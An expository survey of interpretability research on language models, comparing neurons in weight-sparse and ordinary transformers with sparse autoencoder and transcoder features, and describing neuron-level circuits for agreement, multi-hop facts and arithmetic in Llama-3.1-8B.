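Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on tasks such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the model they examined for this task, one neuron in the first MLP layer activates on both kinds of opening mark. A second neuron is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The mechanism uses nine weights. Fixing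 everything else in the model at its average value barely affects performance on the task, but removing the parts in this mechanism ruins performance. Across 20 such tasks, the mechanisms were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same training loss.

For a model of a given size, having fewer nonzero weights makes it easier to interpret but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both interpretability and predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

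### Neuron 2461

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines neuron 2461 in layer 1 of a smaller model of this kind, trained on simple English stories with about 98% of its weights at zero. The neuron's match score averages −2.0. Its highest scores, from 3.5 to 3.9, are on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". Its lowest, from −7.2 to −6.4, are mostly on "is" and "are". Judging by its activations, the neuron looks like a detector of speech verbs.

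The model's GELU activation turns the average token's match score of −2 into −0.05 and the score of −7 on "is" into practically zero. The neuron is almost inactive in both cases, so the low scores don't give it a second function.

The neuron's template has 86 nonzero entries. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one entry at a time to zero, ran the model on 5,000 stories and recorded where its predictions changed. Only 20 entries had an effect large enough to study. For each of these, a language model analyzed the most affected passages and wrote short Python rules for when the entry matters.

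To score a rule, they removed the entry everywhere except where the rule applies, and then everywhere except where it doesn't. Suppose that removing the entry completely raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.001, the rule's "recovery" is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.008, the "inverse" is 0.2. The score is

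score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

or 0.8 in this example. A rule passes at 0.75, provided it applies to no more than half of all tokens.

The 20 entries fall into five groups:

| Group | Entries | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Speech verbs, raise the score | 6 | "said", "roared", "whispered", "shouted" |
| Mental verbs, lower the score | 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood" |
| Modal verbs, lower the score | 1 | "would", "could" |
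| Punctuation | 7 | commas and full stops between clauses |
| Particular words | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

The weights add information to a list of trigger examples mostly through their negative entries. The list shows that "said" activates the neuron and "thought" doesn't, but not whether "thought" lowers the match score or leaves it unchanged, because each token's score is a single sum in which positive and negative contributions cancel. In stories, "she thought" and "she said" occur in similar places, so the neuron may need the negative entries to distinguish them.

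Parts of this account are weaker than the table suggests. The rule for modal verbs fails the test, with a recovery of 0.27, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include it because it fits with the other groups. They list the rule for "as" among the strongest, with a recovery of 1.22, but elsewhere they treat values above 1 as numerically unreliable.

They also suggest that the punctuation entries explain much of the low score on "is" and "are", because these words often come shortly after a comma or full stop. But an MLP layer processes each token separately, so an entry that matters at a comma can lower the score at a later "is" only if the coordinate it multiplies is also active there, for instance because an attention head copied something from the comma. The match score is the sum of the bias and each entry times its coordinate's value, so calculating these products at "is" would show how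 much the punctuation entries lower the score.

This method also relies on more than the weights, because finding out what each coordinate represents requires text. The sparse weights only reduce the number of coordinates to investigate.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Neuron 2461 is a favourable example even for a sparse model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models and checked how many had a rule that passed on new text. They then repeated the check on ten samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably:

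| Model | Passed on one sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model with neuron 2461, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same architecture, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary model, varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These figures may be too low, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and not to meanings. The scores depend heavily on which rules are allowed. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best rule scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the eight tokens before it. But the same restriction applied to all four models, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap between the sparse and ordinary ones. In an ordinary model, single weights almost never have a simple role of this kind.

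Even in sparse models, a readable mechanism may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026) replicated OpenAI's main results in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, but also presented evidence that the small mechanisms left after pruning do not reflect what the full model computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed weights from the full model, so this criticism doesn't apply directly to neuron 2461.

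To study ordinary models, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. The pair is trained to match the original model's predictions when part of the computation runs in the sparse model. The results are preliminary, and a concept found in the sparse model's templates would describe the original only as accurately as the bridges convert between the two.

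## Learned replacements compared with the model's own neurons

Training a whole language model with sparse weights takes a lot of compute. It is more common to leave the model unchanged and train a second network, with a larger set of templates, to re-express the vectors in one of the model's layers. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues separately applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda followed in 2024 with transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer. Both methods spread quickly, but few researchers checked whether the new templates were better than the rows the model already had.

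### How SAEs and transcoders work

Both methods start from superposition. If a vector with d entries is the sum of a few features from a list much longer than d, a network with one template per feature might be able to separate them. An SAE takes a vector z from the model, such as the output of an MLP layer, and computes

f = TopK(W_enc · z + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec · f + b_dec

W_enc has D rows, where D is much larger than d. Each encoder row is a template, and its dot product with z gives the score of one feature. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. The result, ẑ, is a sum of K columns of W_dec, each weighted by its feature's activation. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

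loss = average of |z − ẑ|²

so the SAE has to rebuild every vector from only K pieces. Other designs control the number of active features differently. Some keep ReLU and add a penalty to the loss for every active feature. JumpReLU sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that training finds for each feature.

A low loss doesn't guarantee the right features. Take the two neurons from the earlier example, whose activations are (1, 0) for rivers, (0, 1) for chess and (0.7, 0.7) for French. An SAE with K = 1 can use these three directions as both its encoder rows and its output vectors:

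| Text contains | z | Scores: rivers, chess, French | Feature kept | ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.7 | rivers | (1, 0) |
| French | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7, 0.7, 0.98 | French | (0.69, 0.69) |
| Rivers and chess | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.4 | French | (0.98, 0.98) |

For the last text the reconstruction is almost perfect and the feature is wrong.

A transcoder has the same structure, but it reads the MLP layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y:

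f = TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec · f + b_dec

loss = average of |y − ŷ|²

Apart from TopK, these are the equations of a plain MLP layer, so a transcoder is itself an MLP layer, with more neurons than the original but far fewer active at once. Its encoder rows are templates for the same input vector as the model's own rows, so we can compare the two sets directly. The encoder rows of an SAE trained on the layer's output are instead templates for that output.

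Each MLP layer in Google's Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons. One transcoder Google published for this model has 262,144 features per layer, of which about 47 are active on a typical token. For each layer, its two matrices contain 1.3 billion weights, 17 times as many as the MLP layer they approximate.

### Neurons, SAEs and transcoders on one benchmark

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye and colleagues evaluated all three kinds of unit on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. The table gives four of the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. That layer has 9,216 neurons, while the SAE and the transcoder each have about 16,000 features.

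| Units | Sparse probing | Descriptions | Absorption (lower is better) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.087 | 70% |
| Transcoder features | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.025 | 64% |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.000 | 16% |
| Randomly initialized model | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.007 | 100% |

Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few units to recognize a property of the text, such as its sentiment, and measures its accuracy on new text. The description score measures how well a language model's description of a unit predicts where else the unit is active. Absorption measures how much a simple concept, such as "starts with S", splits across several features. The last column shows how much of the variation in the original vectors the units reproduce. The layer's own neurons reproduce all of it.

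The random model scores 0.798 on sparse probing, even though it was never trained and its neurons represent no learned concepts. Its random templates still respond differently to different tokens, and the classifier can use whichever ones happen to separate the two kinds of text. Most of each method's score therefore isn't evidence of learned concepts. The transcoder beats the random model by 0.056 and the neurons beat it by 0.029. The uncertainty is ±0.15 for the transcoder, ±0.16 for the neurons and ±0.07 for the random model, which is too large to tell whether the two methods are nearly equal or the transcoder gains almost twice as much.

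The random model's absorption score of 0.007 shows that units can avoid splitting a concept without representing it, so the neurons' perfect score is weak evidence in their favor. The description scores are more informative. Keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token raises the neurons' description score from 0.710 to 0.772, which closes most of the gap to the transcoder. Much of the difficulty in describing a neuron seems to come from its weaker activations. The pattern is similar on Llama-3.1-8B, where all neurons score 0.751, the top ten score 0.807 and the SAE scores 0.817.

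SAEs had a clearer advantage in separating two properties that tend to occur together, such as a person's gender and profession. The SAE scored 0.170 and neurons scored 0.041, but Ye and colleagues found this test highly unstable.

One of the researchers also read the top ten texts for 50 random units of each kind, without knowing which kind each unit was. This annotator found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons, 35 of the SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features. The transcoder did better mostly because 16 of its features matched shallow patterns, such as a particular word, compared with 6 neurons. Broader concepts were about equally common, with 8 neurons, 9 SAE features and 11 transcoder features. Geva and colleagues' annotators had found a pattern for every neuron in 2020, probably as much because they used a less strict standard as because the models differed.

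Methods with similar scores can find different features. When Ye and colleagues compared output vectors, 66% of the transcoder's features had a cosine below 0.3 with every neuron, and only 3.2% had a cosine above 0.9 with one. The transcoder may have split the neurons into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the layer doesn't use, but the comparison could not show which.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

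A year later, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder row and output vector closely match one neuron's input template and output vector. Because these models have gated layers, Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the encoder row with the neuron's two effective templates, w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate, and treat the neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

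A close match means a cosine above 0.6 in some of their analyses and above 0.7 in others. Both thresholds are far above chance. The best match between a row and 20,480 random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.08.

The table shows how common neuron features are at the threshold of 0.6, measured about two-thirds of the way through several models. The dictionary is the transcoder's full list of features.

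| Model | Neurons per layer | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 17,408 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

The two shares differ so much because neuron features are active far more often than other features. In Gemma 3 4B, they make up 8.9% of the dictionary but account for 63.8% of activations, so on average a neuron feature is active about 18 times as often as any other feature. This also explains much of the contrast with the 3.2% that Ye and colleagues found, since they counted every feature equally, however often it was active. They also required a cosine of 0.9.

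The rise with model size in the Gemma 3 family is partly due to larger models having more neurons to copy. The number of neurons triples, while all four dictionaries have 262,144 features. But this can't be the whole reason, because the 27B model's transcoder has about 97,000 neuron features in a layer with 43,008 neuron-and-sign pairs, so some pairs must have several near-copies.

Neuron features are less common near the start of most models. At the stricter threshold of 0.7, they make up 22% of activations in the first half of Gemma 3 4B and 53% in the second half. Their share instead falls from 26% to 14% in Qwen 3 1.7B and from 43% to 35% in Gemma 2 2B. Neuron features therefore account for half of a transcoder's activity in the later layers of many models, but not in every model or at every threshold.

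A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron, so it isn't an exact copy. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron, even if we count the neuron as active only when it is among the 32 strongest on a token.

### Agreement between training runs

If a transcoder finds features that the layer really has, a second training run should find them too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature with a similar encoder row and a similar output vector, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

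With TopK and 32,768 features, about 9,800 features appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of them were neuron features. This was 94% of all neuron features, compared with about 9% of other features. Enlarging the dictionary to a million features raised the number of shared features only to 22,000, of which just under half were neuron features.

JumpReLU gave a very different result. In a dictionary of 262,144 features, about 67,000 were shared between two runs and only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred without matching any single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. Their claim that only neuron features recur across random seeds doesn't hold for JumpReLU.

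The starting weights explain some of the disagreement between TopK runs. For neuron features, the cosine between the final encoder row and the starting row was close to zero, so training had replaced nearly all of the starting row. For the other features, the median cosine was 0.48, so much of a typical row was still left over from its random starting values. Two runs with different starting values will differ in that part.

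A transcoder's starting weights can also make it look more like the model's neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each encoder row at a neuron's effective template, 92% of the rows ended with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% when the rows started at random. A match between encoder rows and neurons is therefore much less informative when the transcoder started from the neurons than when it started from random weights.

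### Agreement with the layer's Jacobian

Two layers can produce similar outputs on typical text but respond differently to small changes in the input. A layer's Jacobian describes this response. Each active transcoder feature adds its output vector times its encoder row to the transcoder's Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the original layer's by flattening each matrix into a vector and taking the cosine between the two vectors.

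In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In the later layers, an equal number of the layer's own most active neurons did as well as the full transcoder or better, without any training.

This comparison favours neurons, because the original Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. But a feature that stood for a real combination of neurons should also improve the match, and the other features improve it very little. The measure covers only small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the other features respond correctly to larger changes.

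### Word pairs and middling activations

Transcoders represent some things that single neurons don't. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the one unit that best separates texts with the pair from texts with only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activates this unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

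The neurons still carry the information jointly. The AUC for telling texts with the pair "social security" from texts without it was 0.891 for the best neuron in the first layer, 0.988 for the best transcoder feature, and 0.991 for eight neurons together. A layer can therefore represent the pair across several neurons even though no single row is a template for it.

The size of the advantage depends on the transcoder and the model. For Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained with a modified loss reached 21.7%, while an ordinary TopK transcoder reached only 2.6%. Neurons do better in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLP layers side by side and uses a few of them for each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the neurons matched the word pair 20.1% of the time. A larger set of neurons may let a model give a word pair its own template.

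The word pairs also show that a unit can get a good probing score for a property without detecting it. On 113 other classification tasks, the best single neuron did at least as well as the best transcoder feature in all eight models. In Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.854 for the best neuron and 0.832 for the best transcoder feature. Some of these neurons may only correlate with the property, as the best neuron for a word pair does.

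A sorting test measures more directly whether a unit's activations have a common theme. A language model is given ten texts that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B, and one new text, which it must classify as belonging to A or B. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used each unit's strongest activations, accuracy was similar for neurons and transcoder features. When they drew the texts from ten levels of activation, accuracy was noticeably lower for neurons than for transcoder features.

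This fits the description scores from SAEBench, which improved greatly when only the ten most active neurons were kept. It also fits the criticism of trigger examples, made by Choi and colleagues and others, that a label for a neuron's strongest activations often fails at weaker ones. A transcoder feature keeps its meaning over more of its range, which is a good reason to prefer a transcoder for explaining a particular output when the neurons involved have middling activations.

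### Replacing the layer in a running model

Transcoders also reproduce the layer's output better. For a fair comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token, typically 32 to 128 of them. In Gemma 3 4B this gave a larger error than always predicting the average output. They also put the pruned layers into the model and measured how far its next-token predictions moved, using the KL divergence:

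KL = sum over tokens of p · ln(p / q)

where p is a token's original probability and q its new one. If the vocabulary has two tokens and their probabilities change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), the KL divergence is 0.09. Here, too, the pruned neurons did worse than transcoders.

The order changed after a small trained correction. The corrected layer computes

ŷ = R · (a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k) + r

where the sum runs over the k neurons kept, R is a d × d matrix and r is a constant vector. R begins as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. In Gemma 3 4B it has 6.6 million entries, about 8% as many as the layer's own weights. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, and the same happened in other models.

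The correction is needed because many weak neurons can add up to a large output. Suppose the strongest neurons add up to (4, 0) and 200 weak ones each add (0, 0.02). Together the weak neurons add (0, 4), as much as all the strong ones. If their total is much the same on every token, the constant r can restore it. Leaving out the weak neurons causes more error in Gemma 3, because the model normalizes the layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. After pruning, the normalization rescales a vector of the wrong length and direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this probably explains the very large error in that model.

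The correction also limits the conclusion. In effect, it replaces each neuron's output vector vᵢ with R·vᵢ and leaves the templates and activations unchanged. The result therefore supports using the templates and activations as units, but it doesn't show that the original output vectors are enough. The correction's training aimed partly at a low KL divergence, and Shabalin and Piotrowski mention no matching correction for the transcoders, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from this extra training.

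Even after the correction, transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Adding a direct linear path from the layer's input narrows or closes this gap (the paper is inconsistent about which) but doesn't improve the predictions. Evidently, some of what a transcoder reproduces accurately has little effect on the next token.

### Features checked against known neurons

None of these comparisons has a known correct answer, so we can't tell whether a transcoder feature that matches no neuron is a real concept in superposition or an artifact of the transcoder's training. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model whose correct features are known. They trained it on simple children's stories. It has five layers, a residual stream with 256 entries, and 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. A TopK step after the ReLU keeps only the eight most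 active neurons, so each output of the MLP layer is a sum of exactly eight known vectors.

The neurons in this model are easy to interpret. One responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. In a test of 100 neurons, a language model described each one from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time. Accuracy was 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 1,024 neurons per layer, and 66.7% for an ordinary model with 8,192, so most of the improvement comes from limiting how many neurons are active.

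Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight of them active, as in the layer itself. For each true output vector, they found the closest learned vector. The average cosine was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. By chance, the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24.

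The SAE's poor result is surprising because its assumption, that each vector is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, is exactly true of this layer, and it even receives the vector it has to reconstruct. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that help reconstruction but that the model doesn't use, like the French feature in the toy example. A transcoder has less freedom because its templates must also predict from the input when each output vector is needed. The transcoder had the advantage of sharing the layer's form, but it stayed ahead of the SAE when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features or the rule for choosing them.

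An average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even in this favourable case, a typical learned vector is only roughly right. A feature that doesn't match any neuron in Gemma therefore may not represent something new. Similarly, when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a gated MLP layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B with the same number of neurons, only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match above 0.7 in the copy.

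The same testbed shows how mixed templates can arise. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. Each neuron in the small layer took on parts of what many sparse neurons did, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of its associations. One neuron in the small layer combined body parts after "own"; verbs after "they"; "again" or "in" after "together"; and expressions of time after "upon".

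For each neuron in the small layer, they also averaged the sparse neurons' templates, weighting each by how strongly it was associated with that neuron. The average had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the neuron's real template, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. A polysemantic neuron's row is approximately a blend of rows that each match one concept. The experiment shows that compression can produce such blends, but it doesn't show that neurons in large models became polysemantic this way.

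### Concepts as groups of neurons

If several neurons share a concept, we can look for the group instead of replacing the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", and three neurons in layer 22 were active on the word. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", a second to colours in general, and a third to words that sound like "red", such as "Ted". One of their transcoders had a feature that was active only on "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with that feature's output vector, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron.

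Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, search for such groups directly. They record the activations of every neuron in a layer on many tokens and arrange them in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then approximate it as

A ≈ Z · Y

Each column of Z is a feature, which assigns a weight to every neuron, and the method keeps only the largest weights. Each column of Y gives the amount of each feature on one token. Entries of Y can't be negative, so the method builds each token's activations only by adding features.

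Suppose three neurons have the activations (2, 1, 0) on "Monday" and (2, 0, 1) on "Tuesday". If these are the two columns of Z, a token with activations (4, 1, 1) contains one unit of each feature. The first neuron belongs to both features, so we can't identify the day from its activation alone.

The layer compares its input with each neuron's row of W_in. A feature here is a pattern in the results, so it has no template of its own. Multiplying W_out by a column of Z gives the feature's output vector, which a researcher can amplify to see what the model writes.

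Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than three-quarters of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones, a share comparable to that of public SAEs. When they amplified features to steer the model's text towards the described concept, their features worked better than SAE features in every layer they tested. For later layers, however, the descriptions came from the words that each feature's output vector promotes, which makes the steering result less surprising. They extracted at most 400 features at a time, far fewer than a public SAE has, and it's unclear how the method would work with thousands.

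The days of the week show how the groups overlap. The seven features share a core of neurons, and each also has some neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified these sets separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the score of each day as the next word. Four of the eight sets gave the following results:

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
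| Only in the Monday feature | +2.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Only in the Thursday feature | −0.9 | +4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Only in the Saturday feature | −0.2 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Shared by all seven | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.4 | +4.7 |

The shared neurons promote every day, and the others mostly promote one day and suppress the rest, though Saturday's neurons also promote Sunday a little. The model seems to produce "Monday" by combining neurons for days in general with neurons for specific days. If so, a neuron that responds to all seven days would have a coherent template, but a broader one than a search for "Monday" would suggest. The experiment amplified whole groups of neurons, however, so it doesn't show whether any single shared neuron would work as a detector of days.

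## Removing neurons to test what they do

A neuron that matches a concept may not affect the model's predictions, so researchers also change neurons' activations while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Several papers from 2026 report such experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They identify small groups of neurons that the model relies on for grammar, simple facts and arithmetic, though some of these neurons match patterns that few people would call concepts.

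### Estimating a neuron's effect from its gradient

Ablating every neuron separately on many texts would take far too much compute. Researchers therefore estimate each neuron's effect first and ablate only the most promising ones. The usual estimate is

attribution = activation × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which some measure of the output, such as the log probability of the predicted word, changes with the neuron's activation. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. Setting it to zero should then lower the log probability by about 0.6, which multiplies the probability by e^(−0.6), or 0.55. Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives the gradients of all neurons together.

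The estimate can be badly wrong because the output may not keep changing at the same rate until the activation reaches zero. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. The sum is 2, so a small change to either activation does not change the output, and both attributions are zero. Ablating one neuron also leaves the output at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0.

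Gradients also become noisy when they pass through many nonlinear steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise with relevance patching (RelP) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. RelP runs the model forwards as usual, but computes the gradients as if every nonlinear step were linear. For example, normalization divides the vector by a number that depends on the vector, but RelP treats that number as a constant.

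In a gated neuron, SiLU multiplies the gate score g by a number s that rises with g. RelP treats s as a constant too, which leaves

a = s · g · u

Both the gate score g and the up score u depend on the input. If the whole input grows by 1%, each score grows by 1% and the activation by about 2%, so multiplying the input by the gradient would count the activation twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this step. Arora and colleagues call this the half rule. With a gate score of 2 and an up score of 3, the activation is 5.3. The attributions of the input's entries add up to 5.3 with the half rule and 10.6 without it.

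### Removing a group and keeping only the group

A circuit is the set of parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. To test whether a proposed circuit is necessary, researchers can remove it and leave the rest of the model intact. To test whether it is sufficient, they can keep it and remove the other neurons. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if the model has two copies of a mechanism, each copy is sufficient without being necessary.

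Arora and colleagues use both tests for subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measure m, the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, and compute

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means that every neuron is fixed at its average activation. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula, but with m measured after ablating the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the measure's name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the full model, 0 with no neurons, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

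### Subject-verb agreement

For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 new pairs. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is fewer than one neuron in 2,000, even counting a neuron again for each token where it matters.

Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many parts when they built circuits from the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of its hidden neurons. Each neuron's output vector has thousands of nonzero entries, so one neuron affects thousands of output coordinates. They think the difference arises because the hidden layer has a privileged basis and the output doesn't. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had used the output coordinates, which made neurons look much worse than they are. Circuits built from hidden-layer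 neurons ranked with RelP were about as small as those built from SAE features.

Some of the agreement neurons match recognizable concepts. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 activates positively on plural nouns in several languages. Other neurons match less clearly, such as neuron 12056 in layer 19. It activates negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they", while its positive activations seem to involve Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "are able to".

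In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia models, using pairs of phrases like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". To test whether a group of neurons was sufficient, they replaced its activations on one phrase with those from the other and checked whether the preferred verb changed. This differs from keeping the group and ablating the rest, so their circuit sizes aren't directly comparable with those in Llama.

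Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, learned agreement early, reaching 99.0% accuracy by step 2,000 of 143,000 and ending at 94.8%. Its circuit kept changing after step 2,000. At several points in training, Yao and colleagues estimated the smallest group of neurons at the subject's position that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. The group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, but the same neurons tended to stay in it. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 had been among the 42, and 18 of them were still in the group at the end of training.

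The attention heads changed more. Two heads carried the subject's number to the verb's position early in training, and a different one did later. By the end, 18 neurons and one attention head could account for most of the agreement behaviour. A neuron can therefore keep detecting plural or singular subjects while the parts of the model that use its output change.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

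Agreement depends on grammar, which is visible in the sentence. Arora and colleagues also studied how the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for conversation handles questions with an unstated intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin.

For this question, 257 neurons had an attribution above a set threshold. The researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions, written by the method of Choi and colleagues, seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

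Steering a group of neurons means multiplying its activations by a chosen number. A multiplier of 0 ablates the neurons, 1 leaves them unchanged, and a negative number reverses their effect. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". With the "Texas" group suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This is good evidence that the group represents which state is in question, separately from the request for a capital.

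One neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, has a large effect by itself. Its automatic description is about the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions that ask for a state capital. For most of the questions, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

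The six groups are only an outline of how the model answers. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and left out 234 others with high attributions. They also chose a separate multiplier for each group, from −4 to 4, so they had several chances to get the expected change from each group.

### Neurons that add

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and only then convert 14 into February. To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the residual stream that holds the answer from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave either the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. They can't fully explain why the model sometimes adds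 the extra 100.

The addition happens mostly in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found a small subspace of the residual stream, with at most 16 dimensions, that holds the sum. They then selected the neurons whose output vectors kept more than 40% of their length when projected onto this subspace. A random vector would keep about 6%. This gave 28 neurons for ordinary addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All the neurons for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28 for ordinary addition, except one for hours.

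| Neurons left on in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| All 14,336 | 95% |
| All except the 28 | 24% |
| Only the 28 | 86% |

Therefore, 0.2% of the layer's neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. With only those 28 neurons kept, most errors occur when both numbers are large, so the selection probably missed some neurons that help with large numbers.

### Periodic templates

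Picturing numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, helps show what these neurons match. On a circle with period 10, adding 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 and 16 are at the same place. The model represents numbers on several such circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

Suppose a template points towards 6 on the circle with period 10. Its dot product with the number n is then proportional to cos(36° · (n − 6)):

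| Number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 1 |

Neuron 8409's template has a period of 10, so it matches 6, 16, 26 and so on equally well. The neuron responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", and also activates for seventeen hours after 16:00.

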